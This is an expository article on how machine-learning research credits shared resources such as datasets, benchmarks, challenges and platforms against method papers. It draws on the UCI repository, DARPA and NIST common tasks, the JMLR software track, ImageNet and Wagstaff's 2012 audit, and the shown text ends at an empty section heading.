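# Credit for datasets, challenges and platforms in machine-learning publishing

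## What credit means in machine-learning research and how to compare it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field produce new methods, as well as the shared resources used to evaluate them: datasets, standard tests, competitions, and the websites that host them. Both kinds of work are usually published as papers, but many researchers have complained that producing shared resources receives less credit than developing new methods.

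Credit is recognition that helps a career, such as an accepted paper, a citation, authorship, an award, a job or money. The usual comparison is with the algorithmic paper (or method paper), whose main contribution is a new method or model. Whether a dataset earns as much credit as an algorithm depends heavily on which of these rewards one counts and how.

### The conference system

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences, including NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), whereas researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals. Authors submit finished papers by a deadline, reviewers judge them, and the accepted papers go into a permanent volume of proceedings. About a quarter of submissions are accepted. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track submissions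 in 2025, or 24.52% (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or about 26.6%. Researchers can also publish in journals and still reach the conference audience. When it announced its journal track, NeurIPS (2026) listed 88 journal papers for presentation at that year's meeting.

Reviewing is double-blind, so authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. A paper typically gets about three reviewers. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) asks each reviewer to score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and the paper overall from 1 to 6. An area chair, who is responsible for a batch of papers, writes a provisional assessment. The authors reply, everyone discusses the paper, and the area chair and a senior colleague agree on a decision before the program chairs review it.

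It is hard to say what originality and significance mean for a carefully cleaned dataset. The handbook makes some allowance for different kinds of work. Authors choose one of five contribution types (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results), and reviewers interpret the criteria accordingly. None of the types is specific to datasets, although "use-inspired" covers new tasks and metrics tied to a real-world use. Since 2021, NeurIPS has had a separate track for dataset papers, with its own call for papers and reviewing criteria. The conference publishes these papers in the same proceedings as main-track papers (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* (2026) page also has a separate call for competitions, with its own reviewing guidelines.

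Peer review relies on volunteers, and its results are noisy. NeurIPS had 20,518 main-track reviewers in 2025, slightly fewer than it had submissions, so at three reviews per paper, each reviewer would handle about three papers on average. The 2025 chairs wrote that growth had brought in less experienced reviewers and topics that barely had a pool of experts yet. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private. One rejected dataset paper is therefore very weak evidence of prejudice against datasets, and it would take many papers to detect a pattern.

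Researchers list accepted papers on their CVs. Some of these papers then gather citations, and a few win awards. People who hire or give out grants rarely have time to read all of a candidate's work, so they rely heavily on venue names and citation counts.

### Datasets, benchmarks, challenges and platforms

Papers about shared resources cover quite different jobs, and the jobs differ most in what happens after publication.

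A dataset is a documented collection of examples that its makers release for others to train or test models on. Making one takes data work, which means collecting, labelling and cleaning the examples and recording where they came from. Datasets also need upkeep, which is easy to underrate. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of German bank records that researchers have used since 1994 to practise telling good credit risks from bad. The documentation garbled eight of the variables. In the housing column, for example, it labelled home owners as people who live rent-free. The statistician Ulrike Groemping tracked down the papers behind the data, rebuilt the table of codes and donated a corrected version in 2019, which was scholarly work even though it produced no new method.

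Even a dataset as small as Iris, a classic table of flower measurements, circulates in several versions with slightly different numbers, so published accuracies on "Iris" are not strictly comparable. Other datasets become unavailable. In *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) checked a 2020 survey of educational data that linked to 13 public datasets and found four of the links dead.

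A benchmark is a dataset, or a set of tasks, with a fixed scoring rule for comparing systems. Its makers have to choose what to measure, decide which examples to hold back for testing, and run existing systems to get scores that new systems can be compared against. The best published score at a given time is the state of the art. Keeping a benchmark useful means keeping the test answers out of the training data and noticing when every good system scores near the maximum, because a harder benchmark is then needed.

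A challenge (also called a competition or shared task) has entrants, rules and a deadline. The test data is usually hidden so that entrants cannot tune their systems to the answers. Organisers do their work in a short, intense period, when they write the rules, recruit entrants, run the scoring, deal with disputes and check the winning entries. Their obligation can end there, unless they agree to run the challenge again the next year.

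A platform is shared infrastructure that hosts datasets, results or challenges, such as OpenML, CodaLab or Kaggle. Its success shows mainly in other people's papers. For as long as it exists, somebody must pay for storage, repair the software and answer users. Longjohn and colleagues would also have platforms give each dataset a permanent identifier, number its versions, record its licence, collect reports of errors, and mark datasets that their creators have withdrawn.

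Work on an algorithmic paper can end when the conference accepts it, although many method papers come with code that, like a dataset, needs maintenance. If that code stops working, other people can still reimplement the method from the paper, but nobody can re-create a lost dataset from its description.

### What sociologists mean by credit

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard account of credit in science. *The reward system of science* (2017), by Adèle Paul-Hus and colleagues, traces it to a 1957 article in which Merton argued that science has an elaborate system for rewarding those who live up to its norms. The main reward is recognition by other scientists, and it goes to whoever makes a discovery first, which is why disputes over priority are bitter.

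Recognition doesn't closely follow merit. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly observed that when a famous scientist and an unknown one do comparable work, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named the effect after the verse in Matthew's gospel about giving more to those who already have. It appeared in joint papers, where readers remember the name they know, and when two people independently had the same idea. The evidence is testimony rather than measurement, but it comes from people who had benefited from the effect and had little reason to invent it.

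Recognition also brings resources. Merton noted that an honoured scientist gets better facilities for further work, which brings more honour. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar put this cycle at the centre of *Laboratory Life* (1979), their study of a biological laboratory that they observed from the inside. In their account, recognition brings grants, grants pay for equipment, equipment yields data, and data go into papers that earn more recognition. The laboratory's scientists hardly ever appealed to the norms of science when explaining their choices, and instead talked about them as investments. "This instrument can bring me ten papers a year," one remarked. Latour and Woolgar left open whether such talk expressed real motives or convenient justifications. The scientists who did well out of the cycle had built careers independent of the laboratory's material side, while some technicians' careers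 remained tied to the equipment.

Builders of datasets and platforms are in much the same position as the technicians. The reward system fits their work poorly in at least three ways.

Shared resources such as large datasets may need labellers, engineers, lawyers and subject experts, and if Merton is right, readers will credit the one name they recognise. One laureate told Zuckerman that a job candidate who had published only with well-known co-authors was at a disadvantage, because nobody could tell who had contributed what. A smaller difficulty is that NeurIPS lets authors reorder their names after acceptance but not add any, so a person who takes over a dataset two years later cannot be added to the paper that people cite.

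Researchers get credit for being the first to release a dataset, but maintaining it afterward mostly does not count as a contribution, even when hundreds of later results depend on a correction to its eighth version.

People use data without citing it. A data citation is a formal reference to the dataset itself, as opposed to a mention in the text or a reference to a related paper. Longjohn and colleagues found that machine-learning authors often identify a dataset by some mixture of its name, a description and an associated paper, which makes its use hard to trace. Platforms such as OpenML count downloads and the experiments that use each dataset, but a hiring committee looking at a citation index won't see those counts. Švábenský and colleagues cite a 2023 survey with 6,091 responses in which 60% of researchers felt they got too little recognition for sharing data, though most people in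 most jobs might say they deserve more recognition. Respondents in computing were significantly more likely than others to name citations to their papers as their main motive for sharing, even though such citations are a poor record of the data they contribute.

However, the Matthew effect could apply to datasets as well as to people. Once a benchmark is popular, anyone with a new method has to report a score on it so that their results can be compared with everyone else's, and each new paper makes the benchmark more popular. A few resources could therefore receive enormous credit while most receive almost none.

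### Separate measures of reward

"Rewarded as much" is really several questions, and one kind of work can come out ahead on some of them and behind on others.

The chance of acceptance is the share of submitted papers that are accepted. Comparing it between two kinds of work requires data on rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and some assurance that reviewers judged both kinds by the same standard. Separate tracks undermine that assurance, because a higher acceptance rate in one track may be due to more lenient reviewers, better papers or different criteria.

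Award counts need a denominator. The NeurIPS (2026) list of best-paper awards includes six papers from the main track and three from the Evaluations and Datasets Track (the current name of the dataset track). But the main track's chairs chose from about 85 candidates and the other track's from 15, so a candidate's chance of an award was about 7% in the main track and 20% in the other. Neither the counts nor these rates mean much without the number of papers in each track, and the main track's mix of theory and algorithms further complicates the comparison. Prizes have another problem, which Merton called "the 41st chair" after the French Academy's fixed 40 seats. When the number of places is fixed, some equally good work must miss out, so not winning a prize is poor evidence that work is inferior.

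Careers and money go to people, so comparing them across kinds of paper would require following researchers for years and working out which kind got them the job. Many researchers publish both datasets and algorithms, which makes this harder. A platform may also bring its founders a salary or a company but few citations.

Citations are the most common measure of credit, but averaging them can mislead. In an invented example, ten dataset papers and ten algorithmic papers come out in the same year. One dataset becomes a standard and its paper collects 1,000 citations, while the other nine dataset papers get 5 each. Every algorithmic paper gets 30. The dataset papers average 104.5 citations, more than three times the average for algorithmic papers, even though nine of the ten were cited less than any algorithmic paper.

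| Invented example | Dataset papers | Algorithmic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean citations | 104.5 | 30 |
| Median citations | 5 | 30 |
| Person-months per paper | 24 | 6 |
| Mean citations per person-month | about 4.4 | 5 |

The datasets' citation count is higher by more than three to one on the mean but lower by six to one on the median. The mean is the total number of citations divided by the number of papers, and the median is the middle value when the papers are ranked by citations. The mean suits a funder who is paying for all ten datasets and will be content if one becomes highly cited. A doctoral student who will make only one dataset should look at the median, because nine times out of ten the result is 5 citations.

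The last two rows take effort into account. If a dataset takes 24 person-months and an algorithm takes 6, the ranking by mean reverses. The labour that went into the ten datasets could have produced 40 algorithmic papers, which would have 1,200 citations in total, compared with 1,045 for the datasets. The reversal is fragile, because the datasets are ahead again if each takes less than about 21 person-months. Citations per paper don't show which kind of work earns more citations per unit of effort, and real comparisons rarely go further because hardly anyone records the person-months.

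### Selection

Citation studies mostly count published papers, so they leave out work that reviewers rejected. Suppose the invented example included ten more datasets, each of which also took 24 person-months, and that reviewers rejected them all and nobody ever cited them. The mean for datasets would drop to about 52 citations and the median to 2.5, and a person-month would yield about 2.2 citations. If reviewers had also rejected ten algorithmic papers, the algorithmic mean would have halved too, and the ratio between the two kinds of work would be the same as before. Counting only published papers therefore distorts the comparison when rejection rates differ, and those rates can't be determined from the published papers alone.

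Selection can even reverse what the evidence appears to show. If reviewers were prejudiced against datasets and accepted only outstanding ones, the published dataset papers would be better than average and would probably attract more citations than published algorithmic papers. A reader who saw only the citation counts might conclude that the field treats datasets generously, when the prejudice had partly caused the high counts.

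Rejection is seldom final, because authors revise and submit to another conference. Treating every rejected paper as worth nothing therefore overstates the loss. Other losses are even harder to trace, because a researcher who expects a hostile review may never start the dataset, and a team that keeps a platform running may never write it up. Published reviews are only a partial record. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of every paper it accepts, but it publishes those of a rejected paper only if the authors choose to make the paper public under their own names within two weeks of the decision.

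## 1987 to 2008: shared datasets and evaluations become common ground

Chris Drummond recalls in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006) that testing was not a priority in the early days of machine learning. A researcher could publish a program that learned something without comparing it with anyone else's. That changed in the late 1980s, when a doctoral student in California began collecting other people's data and the US government began testing speech and text systems on its own data. By the early 2000s, a typical paper about a new method reported results on data someone else had prepared.

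### The UCI repository

David Aha set up the machine-learning repository at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) in 1987, while he was a doctoral student there. It was an FTP archive, a directory of files that other sites could copy over the early internet. According to UCI (2019), Aha began with a few datasets that a fellow student, Jeff Schlimmer, had gathered, and did not publicise the collection until it held at least 25.

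By March 1990 the UCI repository held 48 databases in less than six megabytes. Aha (1990), in *UCI Repository Of Machine Learning Databases*, listed databases on mushrooms, soybean diseases, heart patients and the voting records of members of Congress. Most had already appeared in published work. This was deliberate, because the repository was for researchers who wanted to compare their algorithms with results in the literature, as Aha explained in his *Summary and List of Correspondents*. He also listed 97 people, in 11 countries, who had contacted him about the repository.

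The repository relied on donors, who sent files with documentation, and Aha put almost all of the files into one format. The repository did not pay donors, but some asked for credit. Ivan Bratko, of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, supplied three medical datasets on condition that only academic institutions received them and that published papers cited them properly. In February 1990 Aha discovered that the citation instructions for all three datasets referred to the lymphography data, and he corrected them.

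Aha's *List of Transactions*, a log of six months of correspondence, records data work in unusual detail. He mailed tapes to people who could not download the files, including one who had enclosed $10. He replaced corrupted files, asked donors about impossible values, and reformatted most of the collection the same day a user suggested it. None of this work led to a paper. Aha later became director of a US Navy centre for AI research, but he also published well-known algorithms, so his career is poor evidence of how much the repository helped him.

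The repository eventually earned a very large number of citations, but they went mainly to its librarians. An early request, still available on a university page called *dsp links*, was for authors to thank the repository in their acknowledgments and cite Blake and Merz (1998), two of the librarians. The recommended citation later became Asuncion and Newman (2007), and then Bache and Lichman (2013), a change reported in the blog post *UCI Repository Citation Change* (2013). The UCI Machine Learning Repository now recommends a general citation to Kelly, Longjohn and Nottingham. Neither Aha nor the donors are named in any of these four versions.

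An older description of the UCI repository, reposted by Academic Torrents, lists over 1,000 citations, enough to make it one of the 100 most cited "papers" in computer science. By 2019 UCI counted more than 38,000 since 1998, or roughly 1,800 a year. A citation to the repository could refer to any of its several hundred datasets. *Receiving Dates for New Databases and Domain Theories*, a log by Merz, Murphy and Aha, records that in May 1990 Vincent Sigillito donated a dataset on diabetes among the Pima people of Arizona. An author who used that dataset but cited only the repository added to the librarians' citation count without crediting Sigillito.

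The repository has since tried to fix this. It asks authors to cite each dataset separately and, in its *Donation Policy*, promises every accepted dataset a permanent identifier and a licence that requires users to give credit. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation, which had already supported the site, awarded $1.8 million to three senior people at Irvine for an upgrade, but students still did the librarians' work.

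### The common task method

In 1969 John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, compared speech recognition researchers to mad inventors and untrustworthy engineers, and funders remained wary of the field into the 1980s. Developers could produce an impressive demonstration by choosing the speaker and the sentences.

In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding speech research on the condition that every group took the same test. The National Bureau of Standards, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, ran the tests. The linguist Mark Liberman, who has written much of the history of this arrangement, calls it the common task method.

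1. The sponsor, the scorer and the researchers agree on a task and write down how they will measure success. An early task was to transcribe people reading aloud questions about naval ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. Every group receives the same training data, which in this case meant recordings with correct transcripts, and some further examples for practice.
3. The scorer publishes the scoring program in advance. For speech the score is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. A system that gets one word wrong, drops one and adds one in a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 30%.
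4. On a fixed date the scorer releases new recordings and keeps the transcripts. Each group runs its system and sends back the output.
5. The scorer marks all the entries in the same way, and the groups meet to compare scores and explain their methods.

Each part of the method prevents a kind of cheating or self-deception. It hides the answers and stops groups from choosing the measure that makes their own system look best. NIST had no competing system, so it had little reason to favour anyone.

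NIST extended the approach to searching text in 1992, when Donna Harman started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) with DARPA's support. Twenty-five groups took part in the first round, searching a collection of about two gigabytes. Because no one could read hundreds of thousands of documents for every query, the organisers pooled the documents that each system ranked highest, typically the top 100. They paid assessors, many of them retired intelligence analysts, to judge whether each pooled document was relevant, and counted unjudged documents as irrelevant. Other researchers could use the resulting test collection for years, although it could be unfair to a later system that found relevant documents all the original entrants had missed.

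The US government paid the organisers, including NIST's staff, and DARPA bought the data and funded many of the competing groups. Most groups at TREC covered their own costs and got data and relevance judgments in return. DARPA also provided the initial funding for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which opened at the University of Pennsylvania in 1992 and distributes speech and text collections, partly in return for membership fees.

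Organisers got some credit by writing the overview papers and editing the proceedings, and Harman won the Tony Kent Strix Award, an information retrieval prize, in 1999. But a NIST scientist's job did not depend on persuading conference reviewers that a test collection was as original as an algorithm. University researchers who wanted to run a common task lacked that security unless they found a sponsor.

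Many researchers disliked the method. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like being back in first grade, with constant tests and exact instructions. A more serious objection is that groups stop working on anything the score doesn't measure. But the method let small improvements add up, because everyone could see which ideas had worked, and it gave sponsors a reason to keep paying. The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), calls it the "secret sauce" of machine learning.

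### From experiments to bake-offs

Machine-learning researchers outside the government programmes adopted the shared data but usually not the hidden tests or the neutral scorer. In a 1988 editorial, *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Pat Langley, an editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, argued that the field needed experiments because most learning algorithms were too complex to analyse mathematically. Comparisons of different methods on the same task were still rare, but he expected them to become more common "with the advent of standard databases".

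Langley wanted experiments to vary one thing at a time and show when a method works and why. Comparison was only a small part of what he wanted. Researchers could remove one component of a program to see whether it mattered, or add known amounts of noise to the data. They should also work out what a score means. If 90% of the examples belong to one category, a program with 91% accuracy has learned very little, whereas 69% is good when 30% of the labels are wrong. Langley considered artificial data essential because many of these questions require changing one property of a dataset while holding the rest fixed, which nobody can do with real data.

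By 2006, in Drummond's view, the field had ignored most of this advice. In the most common experiment, known as a bake-off, a researcher ran two algorithms on some of the UCI datasets, tested whether the difference in accuracy on each was statistically significant, and declared the algorithm with more significant wins the better one. Langley had urged authors in 2000 to go beyond bake-offs and explain why methods behaved differently. In *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), he wrote that the field had narrowed towards classification and similar tasks and had lost much of its early interest in how programs learn to reason and solve problems.

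Drummond blamed reviewing for part of this. He claimed that reviewers accepted papers with marginal gains because the gains were statistically significant, but rejected novel ideas for insufficient evaluation. He gave no counts of accepted and rejected papers, so this is an experienced researcher's impression. His objections to the data are easier to check. In one UCI dataset of DNA sequences, half the examples are positive, but in real DNA the ratio is more like one to twenty, so a method that does best on the UCI version could do badly on a genome.

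Bake-offs also gave researchers little reason to improve on the familiar datasets, which were free and already available. It was easier to publish another algorithm than to spend months replacing the DNA data with a more realistic sample and then persuade reviewers to accept results on data they did not know.

### Were the gains real?

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to categories, such as good and bad credit risks. The statistician David Hand, who had spent years working on real credit data, argued in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) that much of the apparent improvement in classifiers made little difference in practice.

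One of Hand's examples uses the Pima diabetes data. A rule that always predicts the more common outcome is wrong 35.0% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates two groups with a straight boundary, is wrong 22.1% of the time, and the lowest error rate Hand found in the literature was 19.8%. Linear discriminant analysis therefore achieves 12.9 of the 15.2 percentage points by which the best result improves on the simple rule, or about 85%. That was its lowest share on any of the ten datasets in Hand's comparison.

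Hand then argued that the remaining few points may vanish in practice. A bank, for example, trains its classifier on past customers and applies it to future ones, who may differ because the economy has changed or the bank has advertised somewhere new. The bank may also be unsure what should count as a bad customer. Errors from these sources can easily exceed the difference between two algorithms, and a complicated method that fits past customers very closely may suffer more when the customers change.

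The journal *Statistical Science* printed several replies. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that researchers overhype new methods but denied that this ruled out important progress. He argued that for a classifier that reads zip codes, the ratio of error rates matters more than the share of possible improvement. In Hand's own table, the old method is wrong on 8.3% of a dataset of image segments and the best method on 1.4%. By Hand's measure the old method achieves 91% of the possible gain, yet it makes about six times as many mistakes as the best method.

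Holte (2006) gave more evidence in *Elaboration on Two Points* that simple rules do well, but also described an exception to Hand's argument, since researchers can sometimes compare classifiers properly without knowing how common each category will be or how much each kind of mistake will cost. Stine wrote in his *Comment* that he had expected someone of Hand's experience to offer more examples of complex models failing. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and maintained only that they were smaller in practice than people claimed. He also accepted the zip-code example, but replied that it avoids the problem his bank has because handwriting probably changes little from year to year.

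The weaker claim is well supported for problems like credit scoring, where the data are modest-sized tables and the population changes over time, but it is a poor guide to images and speech. Hand was writing about classifiers, but his argument also points to a problem with how the field gave researchers credit. If stale or badly defined data are the main limit on a real application, the most useful contribution is better data, and comparing classifiers on a fixed dataset gives nobody a reason to supply it.

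### Software asks for credit first

The first organised attempt to change how researchers were rewarded concerned software. Sixteen researchers, several already prominent, made the case in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007). They wrote that few of their colleagues released the programs behind their papers, and that other people often could not reproduce a method from its published description.

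They named six obstacles. Some colleagues did not regard usable software as science, and some wrongly believed that open code ruled out commercial use. Many researchers were not good programmers and did not want to show their code. Vague descriptions could help a paper get accepted by hiding its method's weaknesses, and reviewers let papers through without code out of habit. Researchers also lacked incentives, since fixing bugs and writing documentation did little for their citation counts.

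As evidence, Sonnenburg and colleagues compared a well-known method, which had 766 citations on Google Scholar, with the software for it, which had 78. In biology, by contrast, the published description of one version of BLAST, a program that searches for similar genetic sequences, had 20,540 citations. The comparison is suggestive at best, because some people who cited the method will never have run the software, and the BLAST papers introduced new algorithms as well as a program. But it shows how much a citable paper can matter, since the less-cited software had no peer-reviewed paper of its own.

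To let software earn credit within the existing system, they proposed a special track in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), a free online journal. The track would publish four-page descriptions of programs, which reviewers would judge along with the code. A contributor to the plan explained in a blog post, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), that software needed peer review and citations to attract resources, because resources follow academic recognition and citation.

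The proposal listed eight criteria for reviewers: the quality of the description, the novelty and breadth of the contribution, the clarity of the design, whether the program depended on commercial software, how many kinds of computer it ran on, the user documentation, the developer documentation, and a comparison with earlier programs. A submission did not have to meet all of them. The method could already have appeared elsewhere, because the track was meant to reward the extra work of making it usable.

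The track published its first four papers in 2008, including one on LIBLINEAR, a fast library for linear classification. By September 2013 it had accepted 50 projects, according to MLOSS (2013), the community site associated with the track. The editors were debating whether to accept programs that needed MATLAB, a commercial package. One objection was that reviewers were already hard to find and fewer still could run the code. The editors decided to allow widely used commercial software if the authors could justify it.

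JMLR has since raised its standards. According to its *Machine Learning Open Source Software* page, it now expects automated tests that cover close to 100% of the code and evidence of an active user community, such as the number of developers or of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. The community requirement protects the journal from abandoned projects, but it also means that a program usually has to attract users before its developers can publish the paper meant to reward them for building it.

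JMLR had listed about 240 papers in the track by late November 2026, a few of them ordinary research papers with code attached. The busiest year was 2024, with 26 papers; there were 14 in 2025 and 11 in the first eleven months of 2026. These numbers are tiny compared with the thousands of papers ICML accepted in 2026, but the list includes some of the field's most widely used tools, such as scikit-learn, a general-purpose library whose paper appeared in 2011. Platform developers have also used the track: OpenML's developers published a paper on their Python interface in 2021, and the team behind CodaLab's competition platform published a paper there in 2023.

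## 2009 to 2016: ImageNet, competitions and platforms are built

In 2007, while Sonnenburg and colleagues were asking for academic credit for software, Fei-Fei Li began work on a dataset called ImageNet. Li was a new assistant professor at Princeton University who studied computer vision, the development of programs that interpret images. ImageNet became the most famous dataset in machine learning. It is also a well-documented case of how colleagues treated a dataset before and after it succeeded, although much of the testimony comes from the people who made it.

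At the time, object-recognition programs learned from small collections of pictures. The leading benchmark, PASCAL VOC, covered 20 kinds of object. Li wanted thousands, with many pictures of each, because she thought a program, like a child, needed to see a lot of examples. She took her categories from WordNet, a Princeton database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". In *Where have we been?*, a set of slides looking back on the project, Li and Deng (2017) described their aim as shifting the field's attention from modelling to data.

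### Making ImageNet

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues, 2021), a critical history of ImageNet, reports that senior colleagues at Princeton advised Li against the project because it was too ambitious for a junior professor. Li also applied for federal grants and got none, and one comment on her proposals was that their only strength was that she was a woman. These details come from a news article for which Li was interviewed in 2017, so they are her recollections from after the project had succeeded.

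Schwarz (2025), in *In the hallways of Princeton*, gave a warmer account on the university's own website. Kai Li, a senior computer scientist not related to Fei-Fei Li, championed ImageNet when few others did, and Olga Russakovsky, who later worked on it, praised Princeton for encouraging junior staff to think big. But Russakovsky joined only after the project had moved to Stanford University, and she too remembered that most people saw little in it. She told Schwarz that "prestige comes from building models."

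Search engines supplied candidate pictures for each category, but only about one in ten matched the category, so people had to check them. The team tried three ways of checking the pictures.

1. They hired undergraduates. Li and Deng's slides estimate the job at 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures for each and three checks per picture, at two pictures a second. That comes to 600 million seconds, or about 19 years for one person working without a break.
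2. They considered letting an algorithm do most of the sorting. They gave this up because the labels could then be no better than the programs that the dataset was meant to improve.
3. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Between 2007 and 2010 about 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked pictures, and the team kept a picture only if enough of them agreed.

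Six authors presented ImageNet at the 2009 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), when it held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. Li recalls that the conference gave them a poster instead of a talk and that they handed out ImageNet pens to attract visitors. The poster is weak evidence of hostility, because the reviewers had accepted the paper and most CVPR papers are posters. The clearest resistance came earlier, from advisers and funders, and would not appear in conference review records.

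### The challenge and the 2012 result

In 2010 the team started a yearly challenge, at first in partnership with PASCAL VOC. It used about 1.5 million of the pictures, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and an error meant that none was correct. The challenge drew 35 entries in 2010 and 172 in 2016, and over those years the best error rate fell from 28% to 3%.

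Most of that improvement followed a 2012 entry by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Their entry, later known as AlexNet, was a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, in this case 60 million. It beat the runner-up by more than ten percentage points. The method was not new, but earlier datasets were far too small to set so many values. By 2014 all the high-scoring entrants were using neural networks.

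When the challenge's organisers added a contest to find every object in a picture, fair scoring required them to know which of 200 kinds of object appeared in each of 400,000 pictures. That meant 80 million yes-or-no answers. They reduced the number by asking general questions first, since a picture with no animal in it cannot contain a cat. The labels alone would hardly have made a paper, but Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues published the new labelling method at a conference on human-computer interaction in 2014.

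Alex Berg, one of the organisers, has said that the team tried to retire part of the challenge in 2014 but that companies including Google and Facebook objected, because they liked having a common number to compare. The team ran the challenge until 2017.

### Who got the credit

By 2017 two ImageNet papers, probably the 2009 paper and a 2015 report on the challenge, had 4,386 and 2,847 citations, according to Li and Deng's slides. The AlexNet paper had 13,259, or 1.8 times as many as both together, although it came out three years after the dataset. Later researchers built directly on AlexNet's method, so some of the gap would exist even if everybody cited fairly.

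ImageNet and its makers did very well by ordinary standards. *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century* (Pearson, Ledford and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) lists 25 papers, including the 2009 ImageNet paper and the AlexNet paper, which the University of Toronto reports was eighth. The software library scikit-learn is also on the list. Li became a professor at Stanford and, for a time, chief scientist of Google's cloud business, and Deng and Russakovsky are now professors at Princeton. Hinton shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, but mainly for work on neural networks from decades before AlexNet, so the prize is poor evidence of how the field values methods against data.

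The people who checked the pictures got almost none of this credit. Denton and colleagues point out that the ImageNet team neither named these workers nor disclosed what they were paid. Li and Deng thank 34 people by name on their closing slide, followed by a single line for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". In slides from 2010, the team had asked whether they were exploiting "chained prisoners", and answered with survey figures showing that most such workers had other jobs and wanted extra money.

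Denton and colleagues trace the labellers' anonymity to an assumption that everyone sees the same thing in a picture. On that assumption, one labeller can replace another, a majority vote can settle disagreements, and nobody's judgement counts as a contribution. Their argument is persuasive for ImageNet's categories of people, some of which were insults and depended heavily on the viewer. It is less persuasive for categories such as wombats, which depend less on the viewer. Researchers in many sciences also pay for routine work instead of offering authorship, but without the pay rates nobody can tell whether the exchange was fair to the labellers. Denton and colleagues studied papers and talks by researchers because hardly any accounts by the labellers survive.

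ImageNet shows how large the reward for a dataset can be, but it is a poor guide to the usual reward. Communications of the ACM reported that Bernard Koch, Denton and colleagues examined five years of papers and found that only eight datasets, including ImageNet, appeared more than 500 times each. Most datasets appeared in fewer than ten papers. Some of the advice that the makers of those datasets ignored was probably sound, but nobody interviews them about it.

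The long wait would also have put off a cautious researcher. Li started in early 2007, and the result that convinced the sceptics came in late 2012, while an American assistant professor typically has about six years to earn a permanent post. In the meantime, Li and her colleagues used the dataset for their own research papers, including one on what happens when a program must choose among 10,000 categories. People who only collect data, or who give it to others before using it themselves, do not have such papers to publish while they wait.

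### Wagstaff's audit

A few months before AlexNet's victory, Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), the best-known complaint of the period about what machine-learning conferences reward. Wagstaff counted the kinds of data used in 152 papers from ICML 2011.

| ICML 2011 papers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported experiments | 148 of 152 | 97% |
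| Used synthetic (artificial) data | 57 of 148 | 39% |
| Used UCI data | 55 of 148 | 37% |
| Used only UCI data, synthetic data or both | 34 of 148 | 23% |
| Interpreted results in the subject the data came from | 1 of 148 | 1% |

(Wagstaff mistakenly printed the first share as 93%.) Of the 148 experimental papers, 114 used at least some other data, so the figures for UCI are less damning than people sometimes assume. The last row is the most striking. Wagstaff did not define what counted as interpretation, and a more generous reader might have found several more cases, but it would take dozens to change the conclusion. She noted that researchers had spent years improving classifiers for irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or the study of fungi.

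Wagstaff divided a research project into three stages. In the first, researchers find a problem, decide what data to collect and choose which features of the data matter. In the second, they pick a learning method and measure its performance. In the third, they interpret the results with experts, publicise them and persuade people to use the system. She argued that only the second stage was publishable at the main conferences, because reviewers wanted a "machine learning contribution" and usually took this to mean a new algorithm or new theory. Collecting data falls in the first stage, so her complaint covers dataset makers as well as people who apply machine learning to practical problems. She gave no figures on rejected papers, so her audit does not show how far reviewers were responsible.

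Her remedies were mostly about rewarding the last stage:

- Authors should report results in dollars, lives or hours saved as well as in accuracy.
- Journals and conferences could print short comments on new methods by experts from the relevant subject who had no part in the work.
- Researchers should weigh how many people a solution would help when they choose a problem.

She also proposed six "Impact Challenges", such as a law or court decision that relied on machine learning, $100 million saved through better decisions, and a life saved by a recommended diagnosis. These goals had no data, deadline or scorer, and some would be almost impossible to judge. For example, nobody could show with much confidence that a machine-learning system had raised a country's score on the Human Development Index by 10%.

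AlexNet soon complicated Wagstaff's argument. The Toronto team competed for an abstract score on a benchmark, without consulting experts such as botanists about the images, and the result changed how companies built products. But the team could do this only because Li's group had spent years choosing and collecting the data, which is Wagstaff's first stage. The episode therefore counts against her suspicion of abstract scores and strongly supports her view that this stage deserves as much attention as the algorithm.

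### OpenML counts reuse

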